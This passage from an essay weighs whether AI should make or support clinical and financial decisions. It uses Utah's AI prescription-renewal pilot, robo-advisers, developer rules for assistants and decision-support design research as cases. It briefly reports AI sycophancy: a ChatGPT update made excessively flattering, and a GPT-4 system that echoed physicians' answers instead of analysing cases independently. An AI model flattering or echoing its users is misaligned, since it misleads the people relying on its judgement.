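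*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 44 papers, only one of which was based on empirical research. The papers discussed five tools, but only METHAD existed, and it was a proof of concept. Supporters hoped that such tools would reach small hospitals with no ethics service, while critics feared that hospitals might adjust the tools' predictions to suit their budgets.

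Susan and Michael Anderson defend machine judgement more directly in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a paper in which each contributor gives a separate view. They think humans are poor ethical reasoners, partly because evolution has disposed us to favour ourselves and our own group. A machine need not have that bias. It could learn a principle from cases on which ethicists agree and apply it consistently, and anyone could inspect the principle afterwards.

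The Andersons think a machine can make and act on ethical decisions without being responsible for them. It lacks the qualities that make people blameworthy, which they consider an advantage because they don't want a machine to be capable of choosing to act badly. They hold its designers and builders responsible for its behaviour. This answers critics who think only a full moral agent could judge well. A chess program can find the best move without caring whether it wins, and a machine might likewise identify the kinder option without feeling kindness.

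The chess comparison is limited because the rules of chess define what winning is. To deal with this, the Andersons would not let a machine act autonomously in any domain where ethicists have not reached a consensus. Their own project is a robot that helps care for elderly people, for example by reminding them to take medicine while respecting their right to refuse. Decisions like Ana's remain disputed, so by the Andersons' standard a machine could advise her daughter but should not decide.

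Their hope that machines will escape human bias also needs evidence. Although a machine has no relatives to favour, it learns from people who do, and ethicists who agree about a case may share a blind spot. If most of them underestimated the quality of life with a disability, the machine would learn the same error and apply it consistently to every patient.

### Accuracy, authority and accountability

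These arguments concern three different properties of a decision-maker. It is accurate if its judgements about what is good for people are usually right, or at least ones that careful people could defend. It has authority if it is entitled to make the decision. It is accountable if it can explain the decision and answer for it.

A decider can have authority, good judgment or accountability without having the other two. Ana's daughter may have the authority to decide even if she often misjudges what her mother would want. A perceptive nurse may judge better but have no right to choose. The head of the hospital may have to answer for a decision he neither made nor knew about.

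| Argument | What it tells against | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy | Better information about the patient, and success in tests on choices the machine has not seen |
| No correct answer | Accuracy, but only among options that are all defensible | Nothing, so someone with authority has to choose |
| Stake | Accountability | A person who understands the reasons and will answer for them |
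| Authority | Authority | Permission from the patient or the law |

The case for machines is almost entirely about accuracy. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictors could improve best-interest decisions, and the Andersons argue that good judgement doesn't require responsibility. Even if both claims are right, it doesn't follow that a machine has any authority over Ana or can answer to her daughter.

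Better models will therefore weaken some of the objections, especially the knowledge argument, which depends on what a system can find out about a patient and how well it uses that information. No gain in accuracy would answer the authority argument, because even if a machine were right 99% of the time, the hospital would still need someone to explain its mistakes.

Current evidence supports a limited role for machines. Language models can often give a recommendation that some physicians would share, and they could help a family notice an option or wish they had overlooked. No study has shown that they identify a real patient's best interest more reliably than the people around her. If a study did show this, Ana's daughter would have a strong reason to reconsider whenever the machine disagreed with her, but the hospital would still need some other justification for overruling her.

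## Systems that already act for a person

Many people already let software act for them, mostly in matters less serious than Ana's. Investment programs buy and sell shares for clients, and language model assistants send emails and make bookings. Utah has agreed to let a chatbot renew prescriptions, eventually without a doctor approving each one. These all involve delegated authority, since nobody has to approve each act.

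### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah of an AI system that renews prescriptions. The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but a state programme lets officials waive rules for companies testing AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the process. A patient proves her identity and answers questions about her prescription and medical history, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

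Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days and cover 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. According to IT Brief UK, the list also excludes injectable drugs and ADHD medicines, and patients pay $4 per renewal.

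The system will get this freedom in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed clinician to authorise every renewal in the first phase. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says physicians will review the output for the first 250 patients. The company will then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the system did most of the work but did not yet have delegated authority.

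Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of cases. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of them and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. So out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 720 renewals, the first physician questioned about 65, and neither physician approved about 22. The reviewers also thought 31% of the cases passed to a physician, or about 87 in every 1,000 requests, had not needed one.

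The 97% figure is generous because only the questioned cases got a second review. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals the first one approved. The reviewers worked for the company and relied on information the system had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem its questions didn't cover. Utah has started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but a small pilot can easily miss rare harms. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such harm among 250 patients would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%.

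Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told the Inquirer that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. Eleven board members asked the state to halt the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. In the company's only publication on its technology, which was about diagnosis rather than renewals, Doctronic's diagnoses matched those of human doctors in 80% of 500 online consultations.

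Doctronic's founders reply that delay is also dangerous. One of them, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Suppose Ana had been taking a blood thinner before her stroke, but had run out and could not get an appointment. A quick renewal might have prevented the stroke, but it might also have caused a serious bleed if she had developed an ulcer and not mentioned it.

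A fair test would compare the system with how clinicians renew prescriptions now. When the Utah office considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full health record, it took into account how much information US clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Some clinicians may know little more about the patient than the chatbot does.

Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that in most states the health care provider is liable when an AI tool harms a patient, but that Utah was considering shared liability.

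### Automated investment advice

Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, have managed people's savings since around 2010. A new client answers questions about her age, income, goals and likely reaction to a sharp fall in the market. The program converts her answers into a risk score and chooses a mix of funds to match. It then trades without asking her, for instance by selling some shares after their price rises to keep the mix on target.

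A textbook formula illustrates how a score can become a portfolio:

share in stocks = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance)

The extra return is what stocks should earn above a safe investment. The variance measures how much returns swing from year to year, and risk aversion measures how much the client dislikes those swings. Suppose the extra return is 5 percentage points and the standard deviation is 18%, so the variance is 0.18², or 0.0324. A client with a risk aversion of 2 would hold 0.05 / (2 × 0.0324) = 77% of her savings in stocks, and a client with a risk aversion of 4 would hold 39%. If stocks then fell by 40% and the safe part kept its value, the first client would lose 31% of her savings and the second 15%.

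Both clients have the same forecast, and the difference comes entirely from a value judgement, much like the judgement about the value of a severely disabled life in Ana's case. The client supplies the answers, but the firm decides which answers lead to a 2 and which to a 4. Real services use more kinds of investment and add limits of their own.

American investment advisers are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to serve their client's interest. In 2019, their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out two parts of this obligation. The duty of care requires an adviser to understand the client's situation, give suitable advice and keep monitoring the account. The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must either remove a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

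An adviser can fail you through incompetence or disloyalty. More accurate software would help a devoted brother who incompetently puts your savings into a failing restaurant. But it could worsen the problem with a skilled broker who recommends whichever fund pays him the most, because a better model can let him take more from clients before they notice.

Charles Schwab's robo-adviser was an example of a loyalty problem. It kept at least 6% of each portfolio in cash, and Schwab told clients that a disciplined investment method determined the amount. In 2022 the SEC found that Schwab's own analysis had shown the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. Schwab's bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The firm paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The program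 worked as designed, so testing whether it ran correctly would not have revealed the problem.

The duty falls on the firm, since a program cannot register as an adviser or pay a penalty. The Massachusetts securities regulator said in 2016 that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to meet a fiduciary's obligations. The lawyer Melanie Fein argued in *Robo-Advisors: A Closer Look* (2015) that such services don't give truly personal advice and leave much of the judgement to the client. A client with credit-card debt at 22% interest would usually do better to pay it off than to invest, but a short questionnaire may not include a question about debt.

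Megan Ji replied in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (2017) that the law doesn't require every adviser to examine a client's whole life, and that critics compare robo-advisers with an idealised human. She thought regulators should worry more about loyalty, because a firm can build its conflicts of interest into an algorithm. The Schwab case supports her. But the debt example is still a problem if the client thinks she has bought general financial advice, so the firm has to make clear how narrow the service is.

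### Whose interests the system serves

Medical software can also serve several parties at once. In *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report an argument by Bob Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. He writes that a tool will help bankrupt the health system if it always recommends what is best for the individual patient, but that people will accuse it of running "AI death panels" if it considers cost by default.

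Considering cost is not always disloyal. A public health service has to divide a budget among its patients, and a physician may honestly tell one of them that the service will not pay for a drug. It is disloyal to present a decision about money as a judgement about what is good for the patient. Wachter proposes that tools give clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs. This works for advice, but a system with delegated authority has to choose one option, so someone must settle the trade-off beforehand and tell the patient about it.

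Doctronic has a milder conflict of interest. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found some of its referrals too cautious. The change may be good for patients, but it would also bring in more money, at $4 per renewal. An outside body could reduce the conflict by approving each change before it takes effect.

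### What developers tell their assistants to do

A general assistant takes instructions on almost anything, so its developer cannot list the permitted acts as Utah did. Developers publish broader rules instead. In January 2026 Anthropic released a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should pay attention to a user's request, her deeper goals and her long-term wellbeing. If Claude disagrees with how she wants something done, it may voice concerns but should then respect her wishes. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour her autonomy. It should not encourage her to depend on it in ways she would reject on reflection.

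Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, the assistant should raise concerns and leave the decision to the user. OpenAI wants its models to give less direct advice on personal decisions. In August 2025 it said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a partner, rather than tell them what to do.

Suppose a user tells an agent to put all her savings into one company's shares. Under either set of rules, the agent should point out the risk, but it would not normally override her choice. Anthropic's constitution also recommends pausing for confirmation before a potentially destructive action, because a question is most useful then.

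These rules also address loyalty. The Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. Anthropic lets a business that builds a product on Claude restrict what the model does, but not turn it against its users' basic interests. An employer could therefore limit an office assistant to work topics but could not have it deceive employees in ways that harm them.

Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and traced the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings. Wachter complains more broadly that companies build chatbots "to be sticky", so that people keep using them, which may not be good for a patient.

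Developers also don't owe users the general legal duty of loyalty that an investment adviser owes each client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies entrusted with personal data should have duties resembling those of doctors and lawyers. Such duties would give users a legal claim against a disloyal developer, though courts would have to decide what loyalty means for a product that does so many jobs.

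### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguished several aims a system might have in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Imagine a client who tells her investment program to sell everything during a market crash:

| What the system follows | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Sell everything |
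| Her preferences | Estimate what she would choose, perhaps from how she behaved in earlier crashes or what she would want if better informed |
| Her interests | Do what is best for her, which might mean refusing to sell |
| Values | Do what is morally right by her standards or society's, including towards other people |

Gabriel also separates the literal instruction from what the person meant by it. He thinks none of the first three aims is enough, because a person can want things that harm her, and her interests can conflict with other people's. He prefers to align systems with values, but since people disagree about values, he wants principles they could all accept as fair.

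The systems described here combine these aims. Doctronic's chatbot acts on a patient's request, but only if rules designed to protect the patient's health allow it. A robo-adviser uses a client's stated preferences about risk, and its firm has a legal duty to serve the client's interest. Assistants mostly follow instructions as the user meant them, within limits that developers set based on the user's interests and wider values. Ana cannot give instructions, but a decision made for her can aim at her preferences, under substituted judgement, or at her interests, under the best-interest standard.

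### Paternalism

A system that serves people's interests may override their choices, which is paternalism. On 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the robo-adviser Betterment suspended trading for part of the day to protect clients from volatile prices. Its customer agreement allowed the delay, but some clients were angry that the firm had not told them at the time. The suspension may well have saved them money, but it also stopped them from choosing when to trade their own investments.

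Paternalism by software can be worse than paternalism by a human adviser, because one rule can affect every client at once and clients may not notice that it exists. The people who write the rule also have to decide what is good for people they have never met, and may confuse this with what is good for the company.

But a system that obeys every instruction can fail people too. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he can decide for himself. Betterment's software similarly shows clients the estimated tax before they withdraw money. The developers' rule of raising a concern and then complying also follows Mill.

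People can also ask for restraint in advance. A client who knows that she panics might choose a three-day delay on large sales. If she later wanted to sell immediately, the program would make her wait, but on her own earlier instructions. That justification is convincing if she chose the delay knowingly and can still cancel it through some slower procedure. It is much weaker if the delay was on page 30 of a contract. It does not apply to Ana, who made no such arrangement and cannot respond to a warning.

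### Authority earned through evidence

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its main idea is in the title of Bruce (2026), *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that an agent must have supporting evidence and continue to perform well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Vaidya points out that an agent completing several steps without oversight could harm a patient before a clinician has time to intervene.

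The framework goes further than the policies the AMA adopted in June, which said AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The two are compatible if an agent can earn authority over a limited task while physicians keep the wider decision. That limit matters to the AMA because its policy, explained in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, is that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. Bressman thinks Utah has in effect given a physician's licence to something that is not human.

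Tying a system's authority to evidence is useful in practice because its permissions can grow or shrink with its performance. Utah's phases roughly follow this approach. But the evidence has to cover the same task and the same kinds of patient as the permission. Doctronic's results on diagnosis are little evidence of how well it handles renewals, and good results with blood-pressure pills would not justify adding blood thinners.

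"Earned" is slightly misleading, though, because even an excellent record is only a reason to grant an agent authority, and a patient or legislature can reasonably refuse. The AMA also has its own interest, since its members could lose work to these agents. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing, attributes much of the resistance to economic fears. Those fears may explain some of the opposition, but pointing to them doesn't answer Bressman's request for data.

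### When delegation is reasonable

These cases suggest four conditions for delegating a decision to a machine. The person should consent in advance, mistakes should be reversible, someone should be able to measure whether the system achieves its aim, and a person or firm should be accountable for the system.

| Condition | Prescription renewals | Investment advice | General assistants | Stopping Ana's ventilator |
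|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance | Yes, the patient asks for each renewal | Yes, when she opens the account | Yes, though often in very broad terms | No |
| Reversible | Usually, but a serious bleed may not be | She can leave, but may not recover her losses | Depends on the act | No |
| Measurable aim | Partly, through errors and health outcomes | Returns and costs are, her attitude to risk much less so | Often for the task, rarely for her long-term interest | No agreed measure |
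| Someone answers | Doctronic, though the division of liability is unsettled | The firm, under a legal duty | Often unclear | The physician and the hospital |

Not all of the conditions are strictly necessary. Some public defibrillators analyse a collapsed person's heart rhythm and deliver a shock without anyone pressing a button. The patient has not consented, but almost everyone in that position would want the shock, and the machine can detect whether a shock can treat the rhythm. Strong evidence on one condition can therefore make up for weakness in another.

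Ana's case is weak on three of the four conditions. She never agreed to let a program decide, her death would be permanent, and nobody can measure whether a severely disabled life would have been good for her. Her case meets the fourth condition only because the physician and hospital still take part in the decision and can give her daughter their own reasons.

If the hospital continues Ana's treatment, it can still stop next week, although she may suffer in the meantime. A program that could only extend treatment for a few days would therefore need less justification than one that could end it.

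Some narrower tasks in Ana's care come much closer to meeting the conditions. Certain ventilators adjust how much they help a patient breathe, within limits that clinicians set. The machine measures her breathing continuously, a nurse can reverse a bad adjustment within seconds, and the hospital is responsible for the result. Ana could not consent to this either, but it is part of the treatment her daughter accepted. The ventilator can safely control her next breath without also being allowed to decide whether she stays on it.

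## Designing decision-support systems

The decision about Ana's ventilator meets few of the conditions for delegation, so the realistic role for software is to help her daughter and physician decide. Even then, small design choices, such as which screen comes first and who has to write down a reason, can change what they do.

### Forecasts, values and flip points

A tool can show its forecast on one screen, without ranking the options, and leave the question of how much each outcome matters to another. If it then recommends something, it can also show how different the family's values would have to be for the recommendation to flip. In the earlier calculation, continuing treatment was better if *v*, the value of a severely disabled life, was above about 0.14. The general formula is:

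flip point = (burden of treatment − chance of independence) / chance of severe disability

The result depends heavily on the forecast. With the burden still at 0.25 and the chance of severe disability at 35%, lowering Ana's chance of independence from 20% to 15% raises the flip point to 0.29, while raising that chance to 25% lowers the flip point to 0. A tool should therefore show the range of flip points. If her daughter thinks Ana would value a severely disabled life half as much as independence, continuing is better throughout that range, and the daughter doesn't need to worry about the exact forecast. If the daughter's estimate is closer to 0.2, the forecast is too uncertain to settle the decision.

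This takes developers little work, since they only have to repeat a calculation. The main objection is that a flip point looks scientific even though somebody chose the formula behind it, and that formula may leave out what mattered most to Ana. The physician can reduce this risk by explaining the result in words and asking Ana's daughter what is missing.

Asking about Ana's values before showing the options also helps, because a list of options suggests what the choice is about. Bellenguez and colleagues retell an example from the operational researcher Russell Ackoff, in which workers rejected a cash reward optimised by analysts who had thought only about money and overlooked free time. Scott Halpern found that preselected options in advance directives affected patients' goals, which also supports asking first. This evidence is indirect, since neither case involved families at a bedside.

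Asking people what they value takes time, and they often discover the answer only when they face a real choice. Ana's daughter might say that her mother valued independence most, then hear about the time-limited trial and realise that her mother would have wanted a chance to recover. The tool should let her revise her answer and keep both versions, so anyone reviewing the decision can see what changed.

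### Recording the human's view first

The physician can also record his own estimate before the tool shows its forecast. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Other versions make people wait for the advice or ask for it.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may help exhausted relatives less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias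 from AI recommendations.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether 70 US physicians did better when they consulted AI before or after making their own diagnosis. Each physician diagnosed up to six cases drawn from real patients. One group could use a GPT-4 system from the start. The other answered first, then saw the system's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the other group 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Recording their own view first may have made physicians hold on to weaker answers on the questions that matter most to patients.

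The physicians' answers also seem to have influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. An AI that echoes the physician falsely reassures him, so Ana's tool should produce its forecast without access to the physician's.

The case for having people answer before they see AI advice is stronger for value judgements, since AI has no comparable record of success with them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated that answer, although the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly restored it. Ana's daughter should therefore be able to answer "I don't know yet" before she sees any advice.

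The evidence on the physician's forecast is more evenly balanced, but his first estimate also helps the hospital tell careful from careless agreement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added about a minute per case, a difference that could have been due to chance.

### Abstaining and giving a reason

A tool can abstain if it has too little information, for example because its records include few patients like Ana. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI abstains. In their experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could change each answer after seeing an AI's response.

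For one group, the AI withheld advice on two decisions and displayed only "No advice available". The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they actually chose the two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
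|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also make abstention look better than it is. On two decisions, the AI that always advised told people to switch to a particular good option even if they had already chosen an equally good one, which could have annoyed the self-described experts.

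If the pattern holds in hospitals, abstaining could make physicians more receptive to the forecasts they do see, but families might miss the guidance. Greater receptiveness helps only if the advice is good, as all of it was in this experiment.

Wolczynski and colleagues did not give a reason for each abstention. Ana's daughter would need one, because she might take a blank screen to mean that her mother's case is hopeless. A sentence explaining that the records include only 12 similar patients would prevent this. A developer could also make the tool look more accurate by having it withhold difficult forecasts, so the hospital should count how often the tool abstains and for which patients.

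### Showing uncertainty

A forecast of 20% is more informative with a range and the number of patients it is based on. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which seeing a model's confidence score helped people judge how far to trust the model. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. The drawback is that tired people have more to read and may misunderstand the range.

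A range around a forecast accounts for only some kinds of error. Suppose the developers based Ana's forecast on 400 similar patients, 80 of whom became independent. The 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 24%. In the version of the case where the tool miscounted deaths, her true chance of independence was 35%, far outside that interval. More records of the same kind would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. A range can make a biased forecast look more trustworthy, so the screen should also explain how the tool counted deaths and which patients it left out.

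### Reasons for following advice as well as rejecting it

If a hospital asks for a reason only when a physician overrides the tool, agreeing takes less effort than overriding. Asking for a reason either way removes that difference. *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction in which AI explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Guided reflection is similar to giving reasons, but the result may not carry over to a form that a physician fills in at the end of a long shift.

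Reasons written by the machine are a poor substitute. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors and lay people made more errors when given wrong suggestions, whether these were labels alone or came with reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. Ana's physician has no quick way to check a forecast for a year from now.

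*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even cognitive forcing designs explain only the machine's choice. It proposes tools that help people test their own hypotheses. Ana's tool could do this by listing the evidence for and against each option her daughter and physician are considering.

The best objection to requiring reasons is that people can make up their minds first and invent a justification afterwards. Busy staff may also paste the same sentence into every record. A hospital could ask for one fact about the patient that supports the decision, not just "agree with forecast", and have a senior colleague read a sample of the answers.

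### Contesting a decision and knowing who answers for it

A family's objection has to take effect before anything irreversible happens. Ana's hospital could promise to delay withdrawing treatment for up to 48 hours after an objection, while another physician who has not seen the tool's output reviews the case. The delay needs a limit because it takes up an intensive-care bed and may prolong her suffering.

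A more serious problem is that many people never use such rights, as the low rate of appeals among Medicare Advantage patients suggests. The hospital should therefore ask every family whether they disagree with anything. It should also start a review itself if the physician's first estimate is far from the tool's forecast.

Before the hospital uses the tool on its first patient, it should name someone responsible for each step. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, observes that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. But the chart doesn't show who checks how the tool counts deaths. Naming someone is most useful for jobs that developers and users each tend to leave to the other, such as adjusting the forecast for an unusual patient.

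A list of the people responsible for a decision-support system is easy to write. But if those people lack the time, data or authority to do their jobs, the list can create a moral crumple zone, in which they are blamed for outcomes they had little control over. The list should therefore include what each person can change or stop.

### Monitoring overrides and outcomes

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A hospital can't measure this from its override rate alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four results, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and physicians at two hospitals each override it 100 times:

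| Result | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 820 | 870 |
| Overrode wrong advice | 20 | 70 |
| Followed wrong advice | 80 | 30 |
| Overrode correct advice | 80 | 30 |
| **Correct decisions** | **84%** | **94%** |

Physicians at both hospitals override 10% of the tool's recommendations. Those at Hospital A would do better if they always followed the tool, while those at Hospital B do considerably better than the tool would alone.

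It is hard to know which advice was right. If Ana's treatment stops, nobody learns how she would have fared if it had continued. The hospital can compare forecasts with outcomes only for patients whose treatment continued, and those patients probably had better prospects to begin with. It can't score the value judgements, but it can ask families months later whether they understood the choice. Both checks take staff time, and some families may not want to be contacted.

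### What designers can't settle in advance

Designers have to decide what a tool should measure. Bellenguez and colleagues describe an exercise on this question at a 2023 summer school on the responsibility of algorithms, held in Aussois, France. Participants discussed an article on the harms of navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps, then tried to imagine a more ethical app.

One problem was privacy, since an app can detect traffic jams by tracking individual drivers. Participants considered using satellite images or combined phone signals, and asked what the extra privacy would cost. They also discussed what happens when thousands of drivers take the same shortcut. The app could avoid sending traffic past schools or encourage people to share cars. Participants also discussed how to limit travel altogether. They disagreed about which values mattered most, and their answers could change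 the technical design.

The exercise also required students to understand the proof behind standard route-finding methods well enough to adapt it. These methods build the fastest route out of the fastest routes to places along the way, but this can fail if travel times vary during the day. Suppose a driver who enters a road at 8:00 takes 60 minutes to travel it, while one who enters at 8:10 takes 30. The first driver leaves the road later, so the fastest way to reach the road may not be part of the fastest journey. The methods still work if we assume that anyone who enters a road later also leaves it later, which is usually true.

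Bellenguez and colleagues report that the exercise made participants more aware of the politics hidden in technical choices, but did not measure this effect. Université Grenoble Alpes and INSA Lyon now use the exercise in their courses.

They also warn that nobody can guarantee at the design stage that an ethical framework will cover every effect of a system's use. A designer might include drivers' fatigue and preferences, but a manager may face a situation where something else matters more. Similarly, the developers of Ana's tool might account carefully for pain and disability but include no field for the great-grandchild due next month. A free-text box would help if somebody had a duty to read it.

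### Building ethics into the machine

Some researchers want systems to be "ethical by design", with moral rules built into how they reach decisions. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, argue that autonomous systems need this because they learn, behave in ways their designers can't predict, and may act too fast for people to supervise. In their view, responsibility is a social role that encourages good behaviour, so machines can share it without being capable of guilt, but people keep the ultimate responsibility.

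Their example is a two-step design by Gianfranco Basti and Giuseppe Vitiello:

1. During training, developers add ethical constraints to whatever the system is trying to maximise. A trading program, for instance, would maximise profit only among trades in which the money comes from and goes to acceptable places.
2. Before the system acts, a separate program checks its decision against explicit rules. The checker uses deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. People can follow its reasoning even if they can't follow the neural network's.

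In Ana's case, the checker could block any recommendation until her daughter had described Ana's values. It would enforce simple rules like this one well, but it would also approve the forecast that miscounted deaths, because the forecast breaks no rule. Best interest is even harder to turn into rules, because the checker's programmers would have to resolve conflicts among factors that English law does not rank.

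Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues acknowledge that principles conflict and are hard to translate into algorithms, and that people must keep updating them as societies change. They take some encouragement from evidence that ethical criteria for self-driving cars are converging worldwide. Criteria for decisions like Ana's have converged less, since American and English law still give her past wishes different weight.

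The paper also suggests having several AI systems check each other. This protects against isolated failures, but systems trained on the same hospital records would probably make the same errors. The paper describes the two-step design without testing it, so its practical value remains uncertain.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these measures for high-risk systems. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that this category includes most clinical decision-support software, because medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Ana's tool would probably count as high-risk if her hospital were in the EU.

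Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. Flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after they had been trained to evaluate AI output. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". Article 14 of the Act lets overseers reject bad advice but does not require evidence that they can recognise it.

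The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as Ana's hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for Ana's tool, which forecasts her condition a year ahead, because the logs might be gone before the hospital could compare the forecast with the result. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, but only for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Medical devices come under Annex I, so this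 rule might not entitle Ana's family to know about the tool.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), adds that the EU can limit the Act's requirements where medical-device law already has similar ones.

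Under the amendment, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before these dates only if their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that bought Ana's tool in 2027 and never upgraded it might therefore not have to comply with either article.

### A tool for Ana's case

A tool for Ana could combine these measures in nine screens. It would be unable to change her treatment and would not recommend an option.

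| Screen | What it does | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question | States what is up for decision, whether Ana might regain capacity, and how long the decision can wait | The physician |
| 2. Ana's values | Records what her daughter knows of Ana's wishes, in her own words, with "I don't know yet" as a possible answer | The daughter for what she reports, and a named nurse for recording it accurately |
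| 3. The physician's estimate | Records his forecast and keeps it hidden from the forecasting model | The physician |
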